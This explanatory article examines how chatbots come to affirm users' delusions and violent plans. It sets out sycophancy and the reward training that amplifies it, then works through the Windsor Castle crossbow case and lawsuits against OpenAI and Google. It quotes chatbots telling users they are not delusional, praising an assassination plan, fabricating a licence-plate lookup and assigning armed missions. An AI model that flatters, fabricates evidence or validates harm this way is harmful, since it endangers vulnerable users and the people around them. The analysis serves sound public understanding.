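# How Trusted Chatbots Come to Affirm Users' Violent or Delusional Plans

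## What it means for a chatbot to affirm a dangerous plan

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots, while companion apps such as Replika offer a character to befriend or date. Most people use chatbots for work, study and everyday questions, but some come to treat one as a partner, friend or guide. A few of those people have told the chatbot that they meant to hurt someone, or confided a belief with no basis in fact, and it agreed with them. Courts, psychiatrists and journalists have documented such conversations since the early 2020s. The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis", a term that groups together several different things.

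An invented example helps to pull them apart. A man writes to a chatbot late at night that his uncle has been spying on him for months, that nobody believes him, and that the uncle has to be stopped. The chatbot could reply in at least four ways:

- It could acknowledge the fear: "That sounds frightening, and exhausting too. Nothing you've told me shows that your uncle is watching you. Is there somebody who could stay with you tonight?"
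- It could endorse the belief: "You're not imagining it. What you've noticed fits together. He is watching you."
- It could encourage the act: "Then you know what you have to do, and you're brave enough to do it."
- It could help with the act, by working through the practical side of an attack.

Validation means a reply that treats a user's belief or plan as true, reasonable or good. (Therapists use the word more widely, for accepting a patient's feelings as understandable.) Telling the man that his uncle is watching him validates a belief, and telling him he is brave enough validates a plan. Practical help also validates a plan, even without praise, because it treats the plan as settled. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about advice in general: if a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and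 the chatbot offers only suggestions, it has implicitly affirmed X.

The acknowledging reply recognizes that the fear is real without validating the claim about the uncle or the plan. A published sample in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also combines empathy with disagreement. A user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model reply describes the user as "clearly scared and under a lot of stress" and states flatly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It also suggests calming exercises and a call to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line.

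In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a reply affirms a dangerous plan. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. Real conversations also mix good and bad replies. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT agreed, though only in the sense that his perception had shifted, and advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also told him "You're not lost in delusion" when he was in a manic episode.

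### Delusion and psychosis

A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or both. Mania involves grandiose ideas, raised energy and a reduced need for sleep, and can include delusions.

A chatbot cannot tell from one message whether the man has a delusion. His uncle may really be spying on him, and only time can show whether the belief persists despite contrary evidence. But a chatbot does not need a diagnosis to reply well. It has only the man's word, so telling him "He is watching you" would be unfounded even if the uncle later turned out to own a hidden camera.

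In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) use the term "AI-associated delusion" for a persistent false belief that a user and a chatbot elaborate through sustained conversation. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused the belief, and the same person might have developed a similar belief without a chatbot.

### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It builds a reply a fragment of a word at a time. The model does not learn from one message to the next, so the company's software sends it the context each time, which includes the earlier messages in the conversation and any memories the software has stored from previous ones. The man's fortieth message about his uncle arrives with the thirty-nine before it and all the chatbot's replies. If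 one of those replies agreed that the uncle was spying, that agreement is now part of the text the model continues.

Stored memory extends this across weeks. A saved note that the user's uncle monitors him could reappear in a conversation about something else, without whatever doubt first accompanied it. It is unclear how much this matters in general. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that user memory had made excessive agreement worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

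A persona is the character that a chatbot plays. The company sets the first one, typically a polite and helpful assistant, and the user can ask for another. The persona can also change gradually. Augustin and colleagues describe this as role-play in which a user can, deliberately or not, coax the chatbot over many messages into a part quite different from the one its designers intended. This account doesn't require the chatbot to have feelings or intentions. If the conversation so far reads like a dialogue with a devoted ally, the most likely next line is something a devoted ally would write.

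Relational framing is anything in a conversation that presents the chatbot as the user's lover, friend, ally or confidant. It can be a single line, such as "you're the only one I can tell", or a romance kept up over weeks, as in the Windsor Castle case of 2021, where a man told a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend that he planned to kill the Queen.

### Why training on approval can favour agreement

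Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or elevate the user, even when this makes its response less accurate. Researchers first studied it with factual claims, where errors are easy to identify. Cheng and colleagues broadened the idea to "social sycophancy", in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they didn't, which flatters the user while contradicting them. The broader definition matters for plans because they are neither true nor false.

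Part of the tendency comes from how companies finish training their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to assign any reply a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this raises the rate of agreement with false beliefs. In an idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and rescales the results so that they add to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have larger multipliers, on average, than other replies.

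A hypothetical example shows how much raters' preference for agreement can change a model. Suppose that raters, choosing between a reply that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it, pick the agreeing one 73% of the time. The standard formula for turning such choices into rewards then gives the agreeing reply a reward one point higher. A model that agreed with the belief 30% of the time before training will agree about 54% of the time afterwards with β at 1, and 76% with β at 2.

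If raters reliably preferred corrections, the same arithmetic would reduce agreement. The effect is also small where the model was already nearly certain. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would, with β at 1, still agree less than 3% of the time. This helps protect against false claims about the boiling point of water, but presumably less against those about the man's uncle, of whom the model knows nothing. When Shapira and colleagues measured actual reward models, they found that rewards favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts, and that this bias shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

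People seem to like being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people read replies to an imagined dispute. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The conflicts were deliberately low-stakes, so the results are evidence about what ordinary users prefer but not direct evidence about people with delusions.

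OpenAI has seen the effect in a released product. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an extra reward signal. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the clicks and several other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and the users in a small trial liked the model, so it released the update. It started withdrawing it on April 28.

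### What refusal training is meant to do

Companies also train their models to give safe responses, which means refusing to help with harm, discouraging it, or directing the user to people who can help. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says the goal is to avoid any help with harmful acts while calming the situation and guiding the user to real-world support. Under the approach OpenAI calls safe completion, the model should decline the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest with care.

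A request can look harmless by itself. If the man asks for directions to his uncle's new house, the question seems ordinary unless the reader also sees what he wrote an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training aimed at this problem. It also introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps these notes for a limited time, separately from the memory that personalises replies, and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

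Refusal applies most directly to replies that help with an attack. It applies much less to "He is watching you", which contains no violence and answers no forbidden request but may still remove one of the man's last reasons to hold back. Preventing that reply requires a different rule, such as one telling models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. OpenAI made this rule more explicit in 2025 in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

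### How many people this could concern

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency in a given week, which is the most widely quoted figure, and that the signs appear in 0.01% of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number at 560,000 people.

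To produce its estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and searched its traffic for matches. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that the figures rest on the company's internal classifiers and that nobody outside has verified them. OpenAI itself warned that the estimate might change materially, and that a search for something so rare has to tolerate false alarms. These can outnumber the real cases. If the true rate were 0.02%, a detector that caught nine in ten real cases and wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would flag about 0.07% of users, and about three-quarters of them would be well. OpenAI's announcement did not include error rates, so the real share of false alarms could be higher or lower.

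Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused users' symptoms or whether its replies made anything worse. Any population of 800 million includes many people with psychosis or mania, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. The estimate does not include a comparison with people who do not use ChatGPT or record whether the symptoms came before the conversations. As of early December 2026, OpenAI seems not to have published a newer estimate. When it announced its new safeguards in May 2026, it described high-risk conversations as uncommon and gave no percentage.

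Far more people have some kind of social relationship with a chatbot. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 404 Media). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey could not establish which led to the other. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have social interactions with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University.

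Counting messages gives a much smaller figure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. The figures are compatible because a person can confide in a chatbot occasionally but use it mostly for tasks such as spreadsheets. Trust can also begin without companionship. The patient Shah and Morrin describe had used AI at home and at work for several years, and wrote after recovering that this had led him to see it as a source he could trust.

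### Three dangerous situations

If the man with the uncle does have a delusion, acting on it would mean attacking someone who has done nothing. Other users plan violence without any delusion. Someone humiliated by a colleague may describe the events accurately, want revenge, and look to a chatbot for encouragement. In that case there is no false belief to correct, so a safe response has to address the plan itself.

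Other delusions endanger only the person who holds them. Augustin and colleagues collect allegations, including one that a chatbot told a user they would not fall from a tall building if they truly believed they could fly. The patient in Shah and Morrin's report at first turned down antipsychotic medication, citing a chatbot's advice.

The main subject here is delusion that leads to violence against someone else. The other two situations are covered where relevant, and a person can move from one situation to another. A man who believes that his uncle is spying on him may risk only his sleep, his job and his friends for months before he decides that the uncle has to be stopped.

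## The Windsor Castle case of 2021

In early 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19 and living with his family near Southampton, decided to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Unlike the man with the uncle, whose plan follows from a false belief, Chail made his plan before he became psychotic. In December he confided it to a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend. Police arrested him on Christmas morning in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow, and nobody was hurt. The Queen was in residence, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's statement *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*.

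Chail pleaded guilty in February 2023 to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making threats to kill and to having an offensive weapon, so there was no trial. The dispute was over his state of mind, which would decide whether he received a prison sentence or only a hospital order. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the judge's conclusions after six days of psychiatric evidence at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The facts are therefore better established than in most of the later cases, which rest on allegations in lawsuits.

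The chat messages are records from the time and are more reliable than Chail's journal. He wrote in the journal that he would "remove the parts of me lying", and the court accepted that he may have rewritten entries to fit a story. His explanations to doctors changed over the months, and he never testified.

### A plan older than the chatbot

In 2018 Chail visited Amritsar, the Indian city where British troops killed hundreds of people in 1919. He later said the massacre had angered him. He told Nigel Blackwood, a psychiatrist for the prosecution, that he conceived the plan in early 2021 to give his life a purpose, mainly by avenging the dead. In his journal he dated the idea much earlier, to his schooldays. But he also told a doctor that he had at first exaggerated how long he had been planning.

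His job applications helped to settle the date. Between February and April 2021 he applied unsuccessfully to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces. He admitted making some of these applications to get close to the royal family, and Hilliard was sure that this was true. Pennink and Goode (2023) reported in *Man who attempted to kill Queen with crossbow 'inspired by Star Wars'* that the prosecutor, Alison Morgan, described what followed as a second stage of the plan. In September Chail searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" (Sandringham is another royal residence). He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika 23 days later, on 2 December.

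By then he was isolated. His twin sister had left for university in the autumn of 2020, and his grandmother had died. By his own account, he began to see himself as a Sith Lord, a villain from the Star Wars films, around April 2021. He also reported four figures, three men and a woman, whom he thought of as angels and whose voices he had first heard as a child after sexual abuse.

### Three weeks of messages

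Replika lets users design a companion's appearance and personality and talk to it. Vice's *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen With Crossbow Encouraged By AI Chatbot* describes the companion's replies as mixing scripted dialogue with text from the company's own language model. The app's advertising promised a companion "Always on your side", as Melley (2023) noted in *A man was encouraged by a chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*. Chail called his companion Sarai. He exchanged 5,280 messages with it, many of them sexually explicit, according to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023). This averaged about 230 messages a day, counting both sides, over the 23 days from 2 to 24 December.

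On 5 December he told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. "Absolutely I do," it replied. It also said that it was impressed and that he was "different from the others". Four days later it asked how he felt about role play and suggested a romantic kind. Both he and the chatbot therefore framed their exchanges as a relationship, though he had already been asking about love.

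On 11 December, the chatbot asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and he answered that he would probably die. This time it replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. In the same conversation, he talked about the two of them meeting after death.

On 13 December Chail asked the chatbot whether it thought he was mad, delusional, insecure or all three, and it said it did not think so. By asking, he was at least considering the possibility that something was wrong, and the reply gave him a reason to dismiss it. The next day he described hearing voices in the static from his car radio.

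The chatbot plainly validated Chail's plan. He named his target on 17 December, after swearing the chatbot to secrecy, according to The Journal's *Man who broke into Windsor Castle with crossbow to kill late Queen*. He wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." When he asked why, it told him that he was "very well trained", according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. It also told him that he could do it "even if she's at Windsor". Lee (2023), who covered the sentencing live for the BBC, describes an undated exchange in which Chail asked whether he had to try and the chatbot answered "you have to".

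A day after naming the Queen, he began to doubt the relationship. He wrote that the chatbot loved him only because of its programming and asked how much had been a lie. It answered accurately, calling itself "a robot through and through". On 19 December it told him their love was real.

On 22 December Chail asked the chatbot for advice about going after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. He wrote that he and the chatbot might meet sooner than expected and would then be together forever. He booked a train to Windsor the same day. The judge did not connect the booking to this conversation, and Chail's searches in September suggest that he had had Christmas in mind for months.

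On Christmas Eve he told the chatbot that he would die the next day. It replied that it would never let that happen, but it also agreed that they would be united in death. This agreement greatly weakened its objection, because a man who expects to join his partner by dying has less reason to stay alive.

The chatbot both encouraged and discouraged Chail, but in the exchanges that Hilliard recounts, it objected to the prospect of his dying and never to his plan to kill the Queen. That makes sense if the chatbot was by then playing a devoted girlfriend, who would admire his training, believe in his mission and dread losing him.

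### Why he gave himself up

At 08:06 on Christmas morning, Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing that he would kill the Queen. Four minutes later, after about two hours in the castle grounds, he surrendered to a police officer.

Two months later he told detectives why. He had been hiding in what he considered the perfect position when he remembered "what the woman said" earlier in the month, that his purpose was to live. He said he realised he was not a killer and walked out without caring whether the officers shot or arrested him. When the detectives asked whether he had given up because the plan was failing, he said no.

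The line he remembered is in the chat record for 11 December. It is harder to establish whether it caused him to surrender, because Chail's behaviour on the day he surrendered fits his explanation poorly. He told the officer twice that he was there to kill the Queen. In custody he told a nurse that his purpose was to kill her and that others would then kill him, and on 26 December he told doctors that killing her was his life's purpose. If he had abandoned that purpose in the grounds, he seems to have resumed it within hours. Perhaps he was confused, or was describing the plan he had arrived with. In the sentencing remarks, the change of heart first appears in the February interviews.

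Hilliard nevertheless accepted Chail's explanation, writing that Chail remembered the chatbot's words "and so he abandoned his plan". On that finding, the chatbot that had called the assassination wise also helped to end the attack, through a sentence it wrote when Chail was talking about his own death.

### Three psychiatrists, one set of messages

Christian Brown had overseen Chail's care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, since November 2022. He diagnosed autism, a first episode of psychosis and mild to moderate depression. In court he named the sense of being on a mission, the Sith identity and the relationship with Sarai as features of the psychosis. Brown said Chail had come to believe that the app was "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai", Booth (2023) reported in *Moment police stop crossbow attacker who claimed he was told to kill*. Chail told Brown that the angels had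 encouraged the killing but never ordered it, and that being united with Sarai after death was a fairly large part of his motive. Brown thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given.

Blackwood, who interviewed Chail for four hours in March 2023, found neither psychosis nor autism. He saw a naive and isolated teenager who wanted notoriety and had retreated into fantasy. He considered the angels pseudo-hallucinations, meaning that Chail knew they were unreal, could summon them at will and used them for company. He told the court that the messages were further evidence of a "lack of psychosis", according to BreakingNews.ie's *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late queen exchanged sex talk*. He read them as sexual fantasy, and Chail had asked in them whether the love was only programming. Yet Blackwood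 also thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have bolstered Chail's intentions, even though Chail was not psychotic in his view.

Jonathan Hafferty, who was in charge of Chail's treatment at Broadmoor before Brown, also diagnosed psychosis, with depression of at least moderate severity. He thought the two had critically impaired Chail's judgement and self-control. He described Chail's "emotional and sexual relationship" with the chatbot, Sarai. For several months after the arrest, Chail reported that Sarai was real and that he could see and hear her in the room around him.

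Much of the disagreement was about what it means to know that a chatbot is a chatbot. Blackwood emphasised Chail's ability to recognise that he was talking to an AI. But someone can know that an app is software and still believe that a spirit speaks through it, just as someone can know that a radio is a machine and still hear messages in the static. Brown's "conduit" describes a belief of that kind. Asking Chail whether Sarai was a computer program would not have revealed it.

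They also disagreed about how to interpret his competence. Blackwood argued that Chail had carried out a careful plan, and that severely psychotic people do not apologise for what they are about to do, as Lee reported. Brown answered that psychotic people quite commonly keep some ability to function, and that Chail was simply very polite.

### What the judge decided

Hilliard agreed with Brown and Hafferty that Chail was psychotic by 25 December, partly because of what happened in hospital. The three male figures disappeared before Chail took any antipsychotic medication, but Sarai disappeared only after he started it in March 2022, and the prospect of losing her distressed him. If he had controlled her, he should have been able to call her back.

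The judge found that Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. Chail had tested the belief by asking the chatbot about its programming, but he did not accept the answers and kept insisting that they would be together after death. The judge thought it reasonably possible that Chail's childhood imaginary friends had returned in a new form as he lost touch with reality. Chail also appeared to have a delusion that his life's purpose was to avenge injustice.

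Chail already intended to kill the Queen when he applied for the police and military jobs in early 2021, and Hilliard was sure that he was not psychotic at that time. The judge wrote that the idea "was not itself a product of mental illness". The psychosis came on gradually and became attached to this existing preoccupation.

The judge could not say exactly when Chail's psychosis started, but gave September 2021 as the earliest date. The Journal reported that Chail had bought his equipment before he became unwell, but the judge's remarks do not fully support this. He bought the crossbow in November, when both Brown and Hafferty thought he was already psychotic.

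### Nine years, starting in hospital

Brown had recommended a hospital order, under which Chail would have stayed in psychiatric care with no prison term. The judge, Hilliard, instead imposed a hybrid order under section 45A of the Mental Health Act 1983. Under this order, the offender goes to hospital first and moves to prison once treatment is finished, with the time in hospital counted towards the sentence. Hilliard considered this right because Chail still needed treatment but remained significantly responsible for what he had done.

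The nine years are the sum of three consecutive sentences. For each offence, the judge made a small allowance for Chail's age, remorse and clean record, which left a figure close to or above the usual maximum for such cases. The judge then reduced that figure for mental disorder and took off a third for the guilty plea. Finally, he shortened two of the sentences to keep the total proportionate.

| Offence | Starting figure (months) | After mental disorder | After guilty plea | Final sentence |
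|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treason Act offence | 80 | 66 | 44 | 44 |
| Offensive weapon | 42 | 35 | 23 | 16 |
| Threats to kill | 96 | 80 | 53 | 48 |
| Total | | | | 108 |

The court reduced each figure by about a sixth for Chail's mental disorder. It did not count the chatbot's encouragement separately, either for or against him. His relationship with the chatbot mattered to the court mainly as evidence about his mental state. The Dial's *The AI Accomplice* (2023) described a legal verdict that hinged on that relationship, but Chail had already admitted the offences.

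He must serve half of the first two sentences, or 30 months, before the third begins. If he is in prison by then, the Parole Board can consider releasing him after two-thirds of the third sentence, which is another 32 months. Five years of supervision follow the nine-year term.

### How much the chatbot changed

Chail first opened the program in December, so it cannot have given him an idea that he was already acting on in March, and it had nothing to do with his buying the crossbow. In the last three weeks, though, it could have affected how determined he was, how willing he was to die, and how real Sarai became to him.

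Of these, the effect on the delusion has the best support. Chail had experienced a female figure since childhood, but Replika gave her a face and let her answer him, and after his arrest he told doctors that she and the app were the same person. He wrote throughout the messages of his hope of joining her after death, and later told Brown about it too. This fits the description of an AI-associated delusion, though its roots go back to his childhood. It remains unclear whether he was already fully psychotic when he joined Replika, since the judge gave only the earliest possible date and described a gradual process.

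The evidence on whether the chatbot strengthened Chail's determination is mostly cautious expert opinion. Brown wrote of encouragement that the chatbot "appeared" to have given, and Blackwood wrote that it "may" have reinforced Chail's intentions. Hilliard recorded both views and made no finding that Chail would have acted differently without the chatbot. The messages prove that it approved of the plan, but they can't establish what he would have done if it hadn't. The Dial reported that dozens of the more than 5,000 messages were read out in court. The prosecution chose the ones that reached journalists, and the rest could contain more encouragement or more objections.

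Chail made conflicting guesses about what could have stopped him. On the night of the attack he wrote that not much could have. In February 2023 he told Brown that he would probably never have done it if the Ministry of Defence Police had given him the job. He was psychotic and expected to die within hours when he made the first guess, so the second may deserve more weight, but neither is about the chatbot.

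The court did not examine Replika itself. The company behind the app was not on trial, and the judge made no findings about what safeguards existed in 2021. The company did not respond to questions from the BBC or Vice. The Dial reported that in April 2023, more than a year after the arrest, the company announced that it deleted or edited potentially harmful messages when it detected them. Replika also predates ChatGPT by several years, so its replies to Chail are poor evidence of how a current model would respond.

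Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. So for three weeks the chatbot received explicit warnings that his family did not. A safe response on 17 December would have rejected the plan and urged him to tell somebody who could help. He might have listened, since by his own account a single sentence about living stayed with him for two weeks and turned him back. But on 18 December the chatbot told him directly that it was a robot, and a week later he still expected to meet it after death.

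## Killings and planned attacks alleged in lawsuits

The judge who sentenced Chail had the chat record and the psychiatrists' evidence. The public knows about later cases mostly from complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits in the United States. In a complaint, the plaintiff (the person suing) gives an account of what happened and why the defendant should pay. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and nobody has yet cross-examined a witness.

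Plaintiffs can also make claims "upon information and belief", meaning they believe the claims are true but do not know it first-hand. The law firm Edelson PC filed its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI for a woman it calls Jane Doe, and it makes every claim beyond her own experience on this basis.

A company often responds by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. A plaintiff who gets past this step has shown that the claim is legally possible, but has proved nothing about what the chatbot wrote. The two sides exchange documents later, in a stage called discovery, and a jury weighs them only if the case goes to trial, though many cases settle before then.

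Direct quotations from chat logs are more trustworthy than the argument around them, because the company has the original logs and could expose a fabricated quotation. The selection of quotations is less reliable, because a plaintiff's lawyer can pick twenty messages from months of conversation that make a chatbot look reckless throughout, and the company can do the same to make it look careful.

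### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. He killed her and then himself in early August 2025. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* dates the deaths to 3 August, two days before police found the bodies.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that it was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The other defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft.

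Some of the evidence comes from several hours of video that Soelberg posted on YouTube, in which he scrolls through his conversations with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot tells him that he isn't mentally ill, agrees that people are conspiring against him and says that he has a divine purpose.

According to the bank, Soelberg thought that ordinary things such as receipts, late deliveries and mobile phone towers had hidden meanings, and he relied on ChatGPT to "decode" them. Such a request invites the wrong kind of answer, because the usual response is to supply a hidden meaning. The bank alleges that ChatGPT never suggested a harmless explanation.

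A blinking printer in Adams's home office disturbed Soelberg. ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother knew about it. This made his suspicion much more dangerous because it now included his mother in a plot against him.

Soelberg also claimed that Adams and her friend had tried to poison him in his car. According to Fox News, ChatGPT replied, "Erik, you're not crazy," and then discussed the poisoning "if it was done by your mother and her friend". The "if" formally leaves the accusation open, but ChatGPT had already dismissed the possibility that Soelberg was imagining things.

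According to the bank, ChatGPT told him that delivery drivers, shop workers, police officers and friends were agents working against him, and that he had survived more than ten attempts on his life. It also called itself his best friend and said he had "awakened" it into consciousness. He and the chatbot professed love for each other. The bank argues that this left him with no one to trust but ChatGPT. Adams never used the program and did not know what it was telling her son about her.

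Collins and colleagues noted that the public conversations contain no discussion of killing Adams or of Soelberg killing himself. These conversations are evidence that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's beliefs, but not that it validated a plan. The full history might change this, but according to the bank, OpenAI has declined to give it to Adams's estate.

The bank blames GPT-4o's design, though it describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered the chatbot. It alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge false premises and to stay engaged even when conversations turned to imminent harm, and that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week. The especially sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 cannot explain the case by itself, since OpenAI withdrew it within days and Soelberg's conversations went on for months. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5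 on 7 August, four days after the deaths.

In its first statement, OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings. It listed improvements, including better access to crisis resources and routing sensitive conversations to safer models, but did not address the case's merits.

Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court on 29 December 2025. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to kill his mother, a stronger claim than the public chats support. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes her as writing that ChatGPT created a delusional world he "was more than ready to believe". Her lawyers also say ChatGPT's memory deepened his psychosis by accumulating earlier conversations.

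OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause this second suit because the state case overlapped with it. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerns only whether both cases can go ahead at once. But Seeborg's reasoning distinguishes a chatbot's role in a user's suicide from its role in somebody else's death. A chatbot might encourage delusions that lead to a user's suicide without causing another person's death, and a company might know about only one of these risks.

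The bank's suit is one of several chatbot cases being coordinated in state court. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

### Jonathan Gavalas and his "AI wife"

Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36 and lived in Jupiter, Florida, started using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for help with shopping, travel plans and writing. He was going through a divorce. Within two months, he drove armed to a site near Miami airport, allegedly on Gemini's instructions, and then killed himself. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026.

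Much of the complaint consists of quoted chat logs, so the father has far better access to the conversations than Adams's estate does. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) compares the complaint with police and court records.

Gavalas named the chatbot Xia and often spoke to it aloud through Gemini Live, Google's voice interface. It called him "my king", and he came to regard it as his wife. It allegedly told him that it was a conscious artificial superintelligence in captivity and that he had to free it. Early on, in August, he asked whether they were role-playing. Gemini allegedly said no and treated his sensible doubt as a symptom, calling the question a "classic dissociation response". Chail's chatbot, by contrast, admitted to being a robot when he asked about its programming.

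The story soon included real people. Gemini allegedly said that Gavalas's father was a foreign intelligence asset and that Gavalas should break off contact with him. When Gavalas sent a photograph of a car's number plate, Gemini replied as if it were checking a database, then said the car belonged to federal agents who had followed him home. It had no such database and invented the result, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. While ChatGPT could only interpret what Soelberg described, Gemini, on this account, gave Gavalas new evidence that seemed to come from outside the conversation.

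Gemini also gave Gavalas missions. On 29 September he drove for more than ninety minutes to intercept a truck that he believed was carrying his wife's body, a humanoid robot. Gemini had allegedly told him to destroy the vehicle and leave no witnesses. When no truck came, Gemini called off the mission and said that the Department of Homeland Security had been watching him. The truck's absence might have shown Gavalas that the story was false, but Gemini's explanation made it seem like more proof of the conspiracy.

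Accounts differ on how close this came to an attack. Joel Gavalas's lawyers write that only luck prevented dozens of deaths. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) says more cautiously that Gavalas scoped out a possible violent mission. The complaint's phrase "mass casualty attack" also goes further than the instruction it quotes, which concerns one vehicle and whoever saw it. Still, he did more than fantasise, since he travelled that far with weapons. It is less clear whether he held back. According to the headline of O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old who resisted* (2026), he resisted the call for an attack, but the article itself mentions only a truck that never appeared. Chow writes that he went home because the truck did not arrive.

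More missions failed over the next few days. Gemini then allegedly described death as a way for them to be together, and kept encouraging him after he wrote that he was terrified of dying. He killed himself on 2 October. Chail had also expected to join his chatbot after death, and the bank alleges that Soelberg hoped for the same.

#### The 38 flags

Joel Gavalas alleges that his son's messages triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags at Google and that the company neither restricted the account nor stepped in. IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that no human ever reviewed the exchanges. Fortune (2026) quotes a narrower claim from the complaint, that "no human ever intervened", which could be true even if a reviewer had read the messages and done nothing.

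The family's own lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached Google's human reviewers, O'Brien reported. The number of flags is an allegation. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* mentions neither that number nor whether humans reviewed the conversations.

The lawyers also write that nothing triggered self-harm detection. This is hard to reconcile with 38 flags for sensitive content, or with Google's claim that Gemini repeatedly referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. Perhaps the lawyers mean that no detection led the company to act. Discovery should settle this, since Google must have records of what its systems flagged and who saw it.

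#### Google's answers

A Google spokesperson described the exchanges as fantasy role-playing, according to Wallman in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*. Gavalas may have begun by role-playing, but he would have had little reason to ask whether it was a game if he still knew it was one. He later travelled a long way, armed, because of the exchanges.

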